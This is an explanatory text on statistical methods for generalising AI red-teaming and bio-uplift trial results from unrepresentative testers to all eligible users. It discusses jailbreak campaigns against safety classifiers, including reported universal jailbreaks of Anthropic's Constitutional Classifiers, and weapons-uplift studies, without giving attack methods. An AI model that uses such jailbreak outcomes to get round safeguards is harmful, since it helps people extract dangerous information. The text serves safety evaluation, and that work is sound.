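The bracket containing the population effect is the sample-selection error, which arises when the safeguard affects participants and other users differently. The bracket containing D is the treatment-imbalance error, which arises when the group with the safeguard differs in other ways from the group without it.

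For a campaign that includes n of N eligible users, the sample-selection error equals

(N − n)/N × (effect among users not studied − effect among users studied)

If 400 of 100,000 eligible users take part, the fraction who do not is 0.996, so the error is almost as large as the difference in average effect between participants and other users. The error is zero if everyone takes part, if the average effect is the same in both groups, or if the organisers only want to know the effect on participants.

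Imai and colleagues then split each error into a part due to observed characteristics and a part due to unobserved ones.

| Part of the error | Example in a campaign | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, observed | Testers are more experienced than users | Random sampling, on average; weighting, if the mix of users is known |
| Selection, unobserved | Testers are more persistent than users | Random sampling, on average |
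| Imbalance, observed | One group has more experienced testers | Random assignment, on average; a separate draw for each level of experience, exactly |
| Imbalance, unobserved | One group has more persistent testers | Random assignment, on average |

Random assignment balances the groups only on average. A single draw may still put most of the persistent testers in one group, though a serious imbalance is less likely in a larger campaign. Random assignment has no systematic effect on the two selection rows, whatever the size of the campaign.

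The equation simplifies a real campaign. Imai and colleagues assume that observed and unobserved characteristics do not interact, so persistence, for example, would have to matter as much for novices as for experts. They also leave out measurement error, missing data and people who ignore their assignment, so a careless judge or many dropouts would add error that the table does not include.

### Whether internal validity comes first

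Many researchers consider internal validity more important than external validity. *Quantitative Research Designs, Hierarchy of Evidence and Validity* describes the conventional ranking of evidence by internal validity, with the randomised trial as the gold standard. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues that internal validity matters in practice for AI because decisions about deployment and safety thresholds depend on knowing what caused a result.

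Westreich, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Target Validity and the Hierarchy of Study Designs*, define target bias as the difference between a study's estimate and the true effect in a named target population. Target bias is the sum of internal and external bias, and a study has target validity when that sum is zero. They doubt that a randomised study of unusual people should automatically outrank an observational study of a representative sample, because both kinds of bias count equally in the sum. In red teaming, the choice might be between a randomised trial with handpicked experts and the records of ordinary customers who chose whether to switch a safeguard on.

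Either error can be the larger one, as the invented examples show. When testers chose their own system in the example above, the comparison was wrong by almost 19 points. In the earlier example, where half the testers but only 1 in 100 users were skilled, a perfectly randomised campaign would have missed the population effect by about 9 points. Because the numbers are invented, they don't show which error is usually larger in practice.

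Imai and colleagues discuss two studies of breast cancer treatment. A trial at the US National Institutes of Health randomly assigned 237 women to mastectomy or to breast-conserving treatment. The women had to be willing to travel there for follow-up visits, which made them an unusual group. The US General Accounting Office later examined about 5,000 patients in ordinary medical practice, whose treatments had not been randomly assigned, and found that the results of the randomised trials held for them too. It took this second study to show that the trial's unusual sample did not matter. Westreich and colleagues reviewed the randomised trials that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2016 and found that only 21% discussed whether their results would generalise.

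Westreich and colleagues concede that internal validity may still matter more in most real cases, particularly if confounding reverses the direction of effects more often than unrepresentative samples do. There is some reason to expect this with safeguards, because the population effect is a weighted average of the effects in different groups of users. If a randomised campaign finds that a safeguard lowers success among both experienced testers and novices, it should lower success in any mix of similar people, though by an unknown amount. A comparison in which testers choose their own system can get the direction wrong. If 270 of the experienced testers but only ten novices had picked the system with the safeguard, the safeguard would have appeared to raise attackers' success by about 9 points.

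Internal validity should therefore take priority when deciding whether to switch a safeguard on, provided that the campaign included the kinds of user who matter. The case for prioritising it is weaker when the decision depends on the size of the effect, such as whether the safeguard prevents enough harm to justify blocking some legitimate requests. A representative study with some confounding may then estimate the effect more accurately than an unconfounded experiment on experts.

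Westreich and colleagues regard a randomised trial in a random sample of the target population as the real gold standard. Developers can often do both the random sampling and the random assignment. Assignment is easy for a company that runs its model on its own servers, because it decides which version each person gets. Sampling is harder, because eligible users can decline to take part.

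## From the testers studied to all eligible users

A company that cannot draw a random sample of its eligible users can still correct for an unrepresentative set of testers if it knows how the two groups differ. In the worked example, three quarters of the testers were experienced. If 5% of eligible users are experienced, the company can give the novices' results more weight and recalculate the safeguard's effect.

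The calculation is easy, but it is correct only under certain conditions, which Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019) set out for medicine in *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials*. Their target population is everyone who meets a trial's entry criteria, including patients who never heard of the trial or turned it down. In red teaming, the equivalent population is all eligible users.

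### Invitation and participation

People can be missing from a study because nobody asked them or because they said no. Dahabreh and colleagues treat these cases separately, writing R = 1 for people who receive an invitation and S = 1 for those who then take part. Organisers partly control R, since they choose where to advertise and whom to approach, but they have almost no control over S. The reasons also differ, since a company may invite security researchers because it already knows their names, while a researcher may decline because the pay is poor.

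Suppose the developer in the worked example has 100,000 eligible users, of whom 5,000 are experienced and 95,000 are novices. It invites 600 experienced users, and half accept. It also invites 1,000 novices, and one in ten accepts. This produces the 300 experienced testers and 100 novices. If X stands for a user's recorded characteristics (here, only experience), the probability of taking part is

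P(S = 1 | X) = P(R = 1 | X) × P(S = 1 | X, R = 1)

For experienced users this is 12% × 50% = 6%, and for novices it is about 1.05% × 10%, or 0.105%. An experienced user was therefore 57 times as likely to be in the campaign. If the developer had records only for the 1,600 people it invited, it would think that 37.5% of its users were experienced and adjust the results to the wrong mix.

### What has to be true

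Consistency links the observed results to the potential outcomes. If a tester faces the safeguard, the observed result Y is that tester's Y(1), and Y(1) has to refer to the same safeguard that eligible users would face. Dahabreh and colleagues give the example of surgical trials that recruit only hospitals with a high volume of operations, where results tend to be better. The surgery in such a trial differs somewhat from the surgery most patients would get. A campaign has the same problem if staff review flagged conversations during the test but the released safeguard runs unattended, or if the developer updates the model before release. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, no reweighting of old results can correct for a change in how the model behaves.

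Consistency also fails if one person's result depends on what other people face. Dahabreh and colleagues mention job training, which may raise the incomes of a few hundred trainees but would do less for each if the whole workforce had it. A safeguard might similarly protect less well after release, because millions of users then have a reason to look for ways round it and share them. Finally, the calculation assumes that taking part in a campaign does not itself change how people perform.

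Exchangeability means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who took part would on average get the same results as those who did not. It has to hold at both stages. For t = 1 (with the safeguard) and t = 0 (without it),

E[Y(t) | X, R = 1] = E[Y(t) | X]

E[Y(t) | X, R = 1, S = 1] = E[Y(t) | X, R = 1]

The condition on invitations fails if the developer picks novices whose past requests triggered its filters, since they may be better at attacking than other novices. The condition on participation fails if the novices who accept are the ones who enjoy breaking things. Recording more characteristics makes exchangeability more plausible. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests distinguishing people who are used to AI tools from those who aren't, as well as novices from experts. But the campaign's own data can't show whether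 enough characteristics were recorded, because nobody knows how the people who didn't take part would have done.

Positivity means that every kind of eligible user had some chance of being invited and, once invited, some chance of accepting:

P(R = 1 | X) > 0 and P(S = 1 | X, R = 1) > 0

Entry rules often break the condition on invitations. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For its chemical scenarios, the study required participants to have completed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, and excluded anyone with a major or minor in those subjects. Gupta and colleagues chose these limits because they were studying attackers with a little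 training. Their results fit that target population, but no reweighting can extend them to chemistry graduates or to people who never took a course, although both groups use commercial models.

The condition on acceptance can fail even when no rule excludes anyone. A subscriber who means to do real harm is unlikely to join an exercise in which the company records every attempt. When a kind of user is missing altogether, the organisers can limit their claim to the kinds they studied or give a range of possible answers instead of a single estimate.

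In *Generalizing Conditional Average Treatment Effects From Nested Randomized Trials to Trial‐Eligible Individuals*, Wen, Dahabreh and Chiu (2026) expect a randomised trial with well-defined treatments to satisfy consistency and the conditions on who gets which treatment. Random assignment does not guarantee exchangeability or positivity of participation, however well the organisers carry it out.

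### Averaging over the eligible population

Together, the conditions allow the organisers to replace a quantity they can't observe, the average result if every eligible user faced the safeguard, with quantities they can. Each step uses one condition:

1. E[Y(1)] = Σₓ P(X = x) E[Y(1) | X = x], because a population's average is the average of its groups, weighted by their size.
2. This equals Σₓ P(X = x) E[Y(1) | X = x, R = 1], by exchangeability of the invited and the uninvited.
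3. This equals Σₓ P(X = x) E[Y(1) | X = x, R = 1, S = 1], by exchangeability of those who accepted and those who declined.
4. This equals Σₓ P(X = x) E[Y(1) | X = x, R = 1, S = 1, T = 1], because the developer assigned the safeguard at random.
5. This equals Σₓ P(X = x) E[Y | X = x, R = 1, S = 1, T = 1], by consistency.

Positivity ensures that there are testers of every kind, so the averages in the later steps are defined. The last expression contains only the success rate of each kind of tester who faced the safeguard and each kind's share of eligible users. Statisticians call this calculation standardisation, or the g-formula. The same steps with T = 0 give the success rate without the safeguard.

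In the worked example, 60% of experienced testers and 20% of novices succeeded without the safeguard, against 40% and 5% with it. For an eligible population that is 5% experienced,

without the safeguard: 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 20% = 22%

with the safeguard: 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 5% = 6.75%

| Population | Share experienced | Success without safeguard | Success with safeguard | Effect | Relative reduction |
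|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers in the campaign | 75% | 50% | 31.25% | −18.75 points | 37.5% |
| All eligible users | 5% | 22% | 6.75% | −15.25 points | 69% |

The 22% is the share of eligible users who would succeed if each spent an afternoon on the assigned goal, as the testers did. It does not predict how many will try.

The safeguard's absolute effect is smaller among eligible users than among the testers, because it lowers a novice's chance of success by 15 percentage points and an experienced attacker's by 20. But the relative reduction is much larger among eligible users, because the safeguard stops three quarters of the novices who would otherwise have succeeded and only a third of the experienced attackers. Someone could therefore make the safeguard look more or less effective by choosing which figure to quote from this table, even though both are correct.

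### Weighting the testers

The organisers can get the same answer by weighting each tester. An experienced user had a 6% chance of taking part, so each experienced tester represents about 17 eligible users (1/0.06). Each novice tester represents 950. Dividing these numbers by 250, the number of eligible users per tester, gives weights of 0.067 and 3.8, which average to one across the campaign. Each weight also equals the group's share of the eligible population divided by its share of the testers (5%/75% and 95%/25%).

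In general,

E[Y(1)] = E[ I × Y / (P(S = 1 | X) × P(T = 1 | X, S = 1)) ]

where I is 1 for people who took part and faced the safeguard, and 0 for everyone else. Among users with characteristics x, only a fraction P(S = 1 | x) × P(T = 1 | x, S = 1) contribute a result. Dividing by that fraction restores the group's average, and averaging over all users then counts each group according to its size. This is the standardisation formula in another form.

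Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the answer now depends mainly on 100 novices. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

400² / (300 × 0.067² + 100 × 3.8²) ≈ 111

The standard error, with the same figures for each group as before, is

√(0.05² × 5.7² + 0.95² × 6.4²) ≈ 6.1 points

compared with 4.5 for the effect among the testers themselves. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −27 to −3 points. (A campaign of 111 people with the original mix would have had a standard error of about 8.6. The weighted estimate does better because most novices fail, so their results vary less.)

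If the developer could afford 100 more testers, recruiting experienced ones would leave the standard error at about 6.1 points, while recruiting novices would cut it to about 4.3. Experienced testers are the better choice for finding flaws, but adding more of them would barely improve the estimate of the effect on this population.

Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, give similar advice for software engineering, where inexperienced participants are easier to recruit. Programming experiments often use students because professionals are expensive. Frattini and colleagues recommend that researchers who already have a group of students look for a few senior engineers instead of many more students. They know of no earlier use of transportability methods in software engineering.

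To show how the methods would work, Frattini and colleagues simulated 1,000 people reviewing code with or without an AI assistant. The simulated assistant helped beginners most, and about 175 of the 1,000 people, mostly beginners, entered the experiment. Over 50 repetitions, the plain difference between the experiment's two groups greatly overstated the assistant's average benefit to all 1,000. Weighting and standardisation both gave estimates centred near the true value, though the weighted ones varied much more. The simulation used known effects and a single characteristic, and Frattini and colleagues leave real experiments for future work.

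### Protection against a wrong model

With two kinds of tester, standardisation and weighting are simple arithmetic and give identical answers. A real campaign might record five characteristics with four levels each, which makes 1,024 kinds of tester, more than the number of people in the campaign. Some kinds will then have no testers, so the organisers need a statistical model. For standardisation they model the results, and for weighting they model who takes part, and either model can be wrong.

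Doubly robust estimators combine the two. They start with the outcome model's average prediction for eligible users and add a correction based on its errors among the testers:

estimate = average of m(X) over eligible users + average of w × (Y − m(X)) over testers

Here m(X) is the predicted result and w is the tester's weight. Suppose the outcome model predicts that 10% of novices get past the safeguard, when the true figure is 5%, but is right about experienced users. Its average prediction for eligible users is 11.5%. Among testers who faced the safeguard, a quarter are novices with a weight of 3.8, and the model's predictions for them are on average 5 points too high, so the correction is 0.25 × 3.8 × (−5) = −4.75 points. This brings the estimate to 6.75%, which is the true rate. If instead the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the model's errors average out to zero for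 each kind of tester, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

The estimator therefore works if either of the two models is right. If both are wrong, it may be badly biased. It also does not protect against bias from characteristics that nobody recorded.

In *Extending inferences from randomized participants to all eligible individuals*, Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2017) compared these estimators in simulations where every model was correct. All were approximately unbiased, but the outcome model gave the most precise estimates, the doubly robust versions came close, and weighting alone was much less precise. The same team then used data from a study of heart surgery, in which 780 of 2,099 eligible patients agreed to have their treatment chosen at random and the rest declined. With every method, estimated ten-year mortality among all eligible patients was about 18% with surgery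 and 20% with medication alone. The similar results suggest that the estimates did not depend on the choice of model, but an unrecorded difference between the patients who agreed and those who declined could have biased them all.

Researchers have begun to use double robustness in AI evaluation. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) estimate how a target population would rate a system's answers when the available raters are unrepresentative and some skip sensitive material. They have a language model imitate raters with particular characteristics and use its ratings to improve the outcome model. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, their confidence intervals remained reliable under more severe sampling bias than existing methods' intervals did. Red-teamers could estimate success rates in the same way, although attackers may be harder to simulate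 realistically than raters.

### Data on people who did not take part

All of these methods require data on the makeup of the eligible population, which the campaign cannot supply. The researchers in the heart surgery study could produce their estimates because they had recorded the age, symptoms and test results of the patients who declined. *Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers’ needs*, a paper on medical evidence, likewise stresses that researchers need such baseline data from both the trial and the target population. A representative sample of the people who did not take part is enough, and researchers do not need their outcomes.

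A company that runs its own model already has some of this information, such as each account's plan, age and past use. It seldom knows how skilled its users are at attacking AI systems. Whatever measure it uses also has to mean the same thing for testers and other users. If testers report their own experience in a questionnaire and the company guesses other users' experience from their accounts, the 75% and the 5% may not refer to the same characteristic. Frattini and colleagues raise a similar problem with years of employment, a common measure of experience in software engineering, because someone who has worked twice as long is not necessarily twice as experienced.

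The categories can also be too broad. Wen and colleagues point out that an effect for one kind of person still averages over their other characteristics. If most novices in the campaign are programmers but most eligible novices are not, even the 15-point effect for novices may not apply to eligible novices. The developer would have to include programming in X, even if it only wants to report separate results for novices and experienced users.

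### Why rates need stronger assumptions than effects

An error in the population mix affects some results more than others. If 20% of eligible users are experienced, not 5%, the safeguard's effect changes only slightly, from −15.25 points to −16. But the success rate with the safeguard becomes 12%, nearly double the 6.75% that the developer calculated. The success rate changes more because it differs much more between the two kinds of user than the effect does.

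*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) shows that this distinction holds generally. Estimating success rates in another population requires data on every characteristic that both predicts success and differs between the two populations, whereas estimating the difference between two success rates requires data only on those that also change the size of that difference (effect modifiers).

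Suppose that novices who volunteer have more free time than other novices, and that this adds 3 percentage points to their chance of success with or without the safeguard. The other novices would then succeed 17% of the time without it and 2% with it. Among all eligible users, the rates would be about 19% and 4%, not 22% and 6.75%, but the safeguard's effect would still be −15.25 points. A developer who didn't consider free time would therefore estimate the effect correctly but overestimate both rates.

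Random assignment does not help generalise the rates to all eligible users. Sherry, Passy and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment group-specific inferences in Phase III Randomized Oncology Trials*, explain that random assignment justifies comparisons between groups, but that a confidence interval for one group's result in a wider population depends on random sampling. Of the 774 cancer trials they examined, 446 (58%) reported confidence intervals or standard errors for single groups, although none had sampled patients at random.

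Sherry and colleagues cite a lung cancer drug for which the lower bound of the trial's interval for median survival was 18.3 months, while median survival among patients in ordinary Dutch practice was 15.8 months. An attack success rate for one model, such as the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, is also a result for a single group.

### Differences and ratios

The free-time example worked because free time added the same number of percentage points to the success rate with and without the safeguard. That assumption fails if most of the novices who did not volunteer have little chance of succeeding even without the safeguard. If only 6% of them would succeed without it, compared with 20% of volunteers, the safeguard cannot lower their success rate by 15 points, as it did for volunteers. It might still stop the same proportion of successes, three quarters, which would reduce the rate from 6% to 1.5%.

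Many medical researchers expect a treatment's proportional effect on risk to carry over to new patients better than its absolute effect. Colnet and colleagues give the example of drugs for high blood pressure, which multiplied the risk of a stroke by 0.6 both in patients at moderate risk and in patients at mild risk. The drugs lowered the risk by 8 percentage points in the first group and by 0.6 percentage points in the second. Applying the 8-point reduction to patients at mild risk would therefore overstate the benefit more than tenfold.

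There is also a theoretical reason to prefer ratios for safeguards. Colnet and colleagues show that if a treatment can prevent an event but never cause one, the relative reduction is the share of events it prevents. A safeguard that never helps an attacker fits this description. Its relative reduction is the share of otherwise successful attackers it stops, which seems more likely to stay the same across groups than a reduction in percentage points. The share can still differ, as in the worked example, where it is a third for experienced attackers and three quarters for novices.

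Organisers have to choose between the two assumptions. Wang, Levis and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference under transportability assumptions for conditional relative effect measures*, note that the ratio and the difference cannot both carry over unless the treatment has no average effect or some stronger condition holds. In the novice example, if the ratio is constant, the success rate drops by 15 points among volunteers and 4.5 points among the rest. The drops would be equal only if both groups started with the same success rate.

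The choice can matter more than the correction for experience did. If the ratio carries over, and experienced users who stayed away resemble those who took part, success among eligible users falls from

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 6% = 8.7%

to

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1.5% = 3.4%

This is an effect of about −5.3 points, roughly a third of the −15.25 that standardisation gave. The relative reduction is about 61%, fairly close to the earlier 69%.

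Ratios are harder to average than differences. The overall effect of −15.25 points is the average of −20 and −15, weighted by the number of users of each kind. Applying the same weights to the relative reductions of 33% and 75% gives 73%, not the correct 69%. The correct weights are each group's share of the successes that would occur without the safeguard, and experienced users account for 3 of those 22 points. Odds ratios, which are produced by a common method called logistic regression, cannot be averaged this way whatever the weights. Colnet and colleagues give an example in which the odds ratio is about 0.17 among women and among men but 0.26 overall. They also note that health authorities recommend reporting both absolute and relative effects, which would be sensible for safeguards too.

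Carrying over a ratio, unlike standardisation, requires results from the target population without the new treatment. Wang and colleagues multiply the trial's ratio for each kind of patient by the results of similar patients who get only the existing treatment. A developer with a new safeguard has a large comparable group, because all its current customers use the model without the safeguard. But the customers' records would not contain the 6%, since few customers spend an afternoon on an assigned goal. The records would give a success rate for whatever customers choose to attempt, which is a different estimand and probably a more useful one for a decision about release.

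## Who takes part: red-team pools and trial volunteers

Weighting testers to resemble eligible users helps only if organisers know which differences between the two groups change the results. The evidence on this is patchy because most organisers record little about participants and nothing about people who do not take part.

Ganguli and colleagues ran a red-teaming campaign at Anthropic in 2022, and 115 of their 324 crowdworkers answered a demographic survey. About two thirds of those who answered had a college degree, compared with a third of the US population, and none reported being under 25. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not check whether graduates or older people attacked the model differently.

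The 50 or so people who made most of the attacks averaged roughly 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. A success rate calculated over all attacks therefore gives each prolific worker about 22 times the weight of one of the others, so the rate for any single model mostly reflects those 50 people's results.

Pay affected the attacks too. Most of the crowdworkers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some reused a single template with a few words changed, which let them finish faster. Someone who really wanted a harmful answer would have little reason to reuse a template this way.

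A pool can also miss whole kinds of attack. The models were trained partly on Python code, yet none of the crowdworkers' attacks tested the models' ability to write code. In informal tests, Anthropic's researchers found successful types of attack that were absent from the crowdworkers' data.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared the topics of conversations from four sources, using between 3,000 and 4,000 from each. Three were red-teaming sets, from Anthropic's crowdworkers, an event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and Google DeepMind's own campaign. The fourth was real conversations in which users had flagged a bad response. The largest group in the Anthropic set was requests for help with malicious acts (21%), while the largest in the DEF CON set was questions about the model's training and the refusals that followed (18%). Advice and recommendations made up 30% of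 the flagged user conversations, but about 1% or less of each red-teaming set. The organisers had given their testers different instructions, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the people themselves.

### Skill and the people who give up

In September 2025 the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box held a ten-day AI red-teaming contest with 11 tasks. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 were active. About 98% of the active players solved the first task, but only 34% solved the last.

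However, a player counted as active only after solving at least one task. This excludes anyone who tried and failed every time, so nearly all active players solved the easiest task, as one would expect. Of everyone who registered, 42% solved the first task and 15% the last. Of the 170 active players who started the last task, 44% solved it. Bozdemir and colleagues do not report how many people tried, including those who never succeeded, which is the denominator a company needs to estimate how well a safeguard would hold up against people who make a serious attempt.

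The published counts imply that 72 (59%) of the 123 players who solved all ten other tasks also solved the last one. Only two of the remaining 94 players solved it, although half of those 94 never tried. If one eligible user in 20 resembled the stronger group and the rest resembled the weaker one, about 5% of eligible users would solve the last task. This estimate is probably too high, because everyone in both groups had chosen to enter a hacking contest.

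These figures don't separate skill from persistence, but together the two clearly have a large effect on success rates. The first task would hardly have shown this, because almost every active player solved it. The make-up of a pool probably matters most when a safeguard stops some attackers but not others.

### An invited pool and a public one

Two pools of testers attacked one of Anthropic's safeguards within a few months of each other, with seemingly opposite results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic invited outside testers to attack a prototype system that blocks knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers had to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. According to the company's account, which Willison quotes, 183 active participants spent more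 than 3,000 hours trying over two months, for rewards of up to $15,000, and none succeeded.

Anthropic then ran a public demonstration with eight questions until 10 February 2025. According to an unofficial web summary, also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, four of the 339 active participants got through all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

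Chance could explain the results, so they don't establish that the public pool contained better attackers. If every participant had a 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, a pool of 183 would contain no successes 58% of the time. Even at a rate of four in 339, it would contain none about 11% of the time. At the usual 95% level, finding no successes among 183 people is compatible with each person having a chance as high as 1.6%, so the first result did not rule out the second.

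The two exercises also differed in the number of questions, and Anthropic may have changed the system in between, so nobody can tell from these outcomes whether it mattered who took part. They do show that a pool of a few hundred people, however hard they work, is too small to establish that no eligible user could succeed.

Willison objected to the goal itself because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. In the invited programme, a tester who got nine answers out of ten counted as a failure, so the zero is a poor guide to how many people could get some dangerous information out of the model.

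### Identity and lived experience

Weidinger and colleagues tested whether members of a demographic group are better than outsiders at finding hate speech and stereotypes about that group, and found no significant difference in success. The test was part of a Google DeepMind campaign in January 2024, in which 225 people tried to make a model break its content rules. They planned for group members to carry out half of the attacks about their group and outsiders the other half.

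Identity made more difference to how people judged the conversations. Judges from the targeted group thought the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other judges. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only 17% of the conversations had judges of both kinds, so part of the difference may come from the conversations rather than the judges.

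Group members seemed to object more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders seemed to object more often when the model failed to challenge something offensive a user had said.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, worked only with people targeted by a stereotype. These were students and graduates of South Korea's regional universities, whom many South Koreans regard as less able than graduates of Seoul universities. The researchers selected 20 participants from 117 volunteers. Each participant had 45 minutes to make a chatbot of their choice produce the stereotype. The participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 of them (63%) as successful.

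Many participants based their attacks on discrimination they had experienced or feared. A private tutor, for example, had the chatbot play a parent who looked down on a tutor from a regional university. Kim and colleagues conclude that participants turned their experience into expertise. This is plausible, but the study included no outsiders for comparison, and the same people made and judged the attacks. Given the results at Google DeepMind, a high success rate might reflect stricter judging as much as better attacks.

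Kim and colleagues also excluded seven volunteers whose questionnaire answers suggested a risk of serious distress. This was sensible, since distress rose markedly even among those who took part. But the people whom a stereotype has hurt most may also judge a chatbot's answers most severely, and excluding them for their protection leaves out their judgements. Positivity fails here for a good reason, so organisers should narrow their claims instead of recruiting the missing people.

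A company whose judges mostly come from outside the targeted groups will probably underestimate how often those groups would find a response hateful. Recruiting members of those groups as attackers would not correct this if other people still judge the responses.

### Volunteers in trials of AI assistance

Human uplift trials measure how much AI improves what a person can do. Researchers randomly assign some volunteers to work with AI and others without it, then compare how well they do. Several of these trials test whether AI would help an amateur make a weapon, so the volunteers stand in for people who want to make one and would be unlikely to join a trial.

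*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 adults in the Boston area who were free for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Volunteers could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. Most (81%) were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

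Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The volunteers worked on five laboratory tasks over 39 four-hour sessions, without human guidance. The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks, which together model the main steps of producing a virus.

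In the AI group, four people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was therefore 0.79 times the internet group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A null result from such a trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, even for the people who took part.

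Other results from the trial suggest some benefit. On cell culture, one of the three core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (P = 0.059). In a post hoc analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group got through. For volunteers like these, a modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely.

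### A different task, a much larger effect

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices questions and programming problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI access were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were mostly from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

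The interval for accuracy on a computer starts just above the upper end of the interval for a typical laboratory task. Both studies can be right, because answering a question about a procedure takes knowledge, which a chatbot can supply, while carrying the procedure out also takes manual skill. Volunteers in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

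The participants also differed. The 57 people in the computer study were new to biology, but some had experience testing AI models or writing prompts, and some were expert red-teamers. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tasks, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 could program and did the coding problems, each working either with AI or without it throughout. An average over these two groups doesn't represent any obvious population of users, and it depends heavily on how ten people performed.

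Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot with another kind of novice, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Four of the five with AI finished the task within two attempts, as did three of the five without it. Staff helped anyone who got stuck. The groups were too small to show much about the size of the effect, and employees of a national laboratory are an unusual group.

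Amazon's study, which Gupta and colleagues describe, was much larger. The company invited more than 7,000 people to a planning exercise, over 2,000 registered, and 527 produced usable results. The study found material uplift in only one of four weapon domains, radiological. Most of its participants had taken at least one relevant college course, which the Boston and Los Alamos studies did not require. "Novice" therefore means something different in each of the four studies, so comparing their results also means comparing different populations.

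### To whom the laboratory result applies

The Boston trial can't show how much AI would help people with more training, because its entry rules excluded them. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people may use AI better, since they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a more precise question. But trained people are also more likely to succeed without AI, which leaves less room for improvement, and either effect could be larger.

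Hong and colleagues tested whether the benefit of AI on cell culture depended on the volunteers' experience, and found no significant difference by biology experience (P = 0.27) or earlier use of AI (P = 0.12). These results are only weak evidence that experience does not matter. As a rough rule, detecting a difference between two equal subgroups takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size, and in this trial even the overall effect on cell culture was not statistically significant. The trial was also designed to include only a narrow range of experience.

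Motivation is harder still to study. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviewees said that nobody can recruit the malicious or highly capable attackers who matter most for safety decisions, so researchers use students or professionals, whose incentives and constraints differ from those of real attackers. Cost leads to similar compromises. One interviewee studied AI in legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

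The Boston volunteers received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. They could not study the tasks outside the sessions or ask anyone for help. These rules made the comparison between the groups cleaner, but a determined attacker would not follow them. Working longer and getting help would probably raise success both with and without AI, so it is unclear whether AI would then make a larger or smaller difference.

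Among the 128 volunteers who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture. This 17-point gap, compared with 14 points among all volunteers, is a small hint that AI may help persistent people more. But attendance came after random assignment, so the people who kept attending in one group may have differed from those who did in the other.

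Amazon tried to account for motivation by giving each participant a profile of an imaginary attacker, including a life history and motives, and asking them to adopt that person's point of view. This may make their plans more realistic, but it can't give a paid volunteer the persistence of someone who has spent months on a real plot, or that person's fear of getting caught.

For ordinary customers, the trial may instead overstate how much AI helps, because the volunteers used models without safety classifiers. The size of this difference is uncertain. In the computer study, where models could refuse, about 90% of participants still reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

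Later models are a different treatment, and reweighting the volunteers cannot correct for that. The treatment also changed slightly during the trial, since GPT-5 became available to the AI group about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

Users' skills also change over time. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete beginner to gain little from AI at first, but possibly much more after six months of practice. The computer study partly supports this, because Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often did better than novices working with them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. If users learn to get more of that help, uplift will grow even if the model stays the same.

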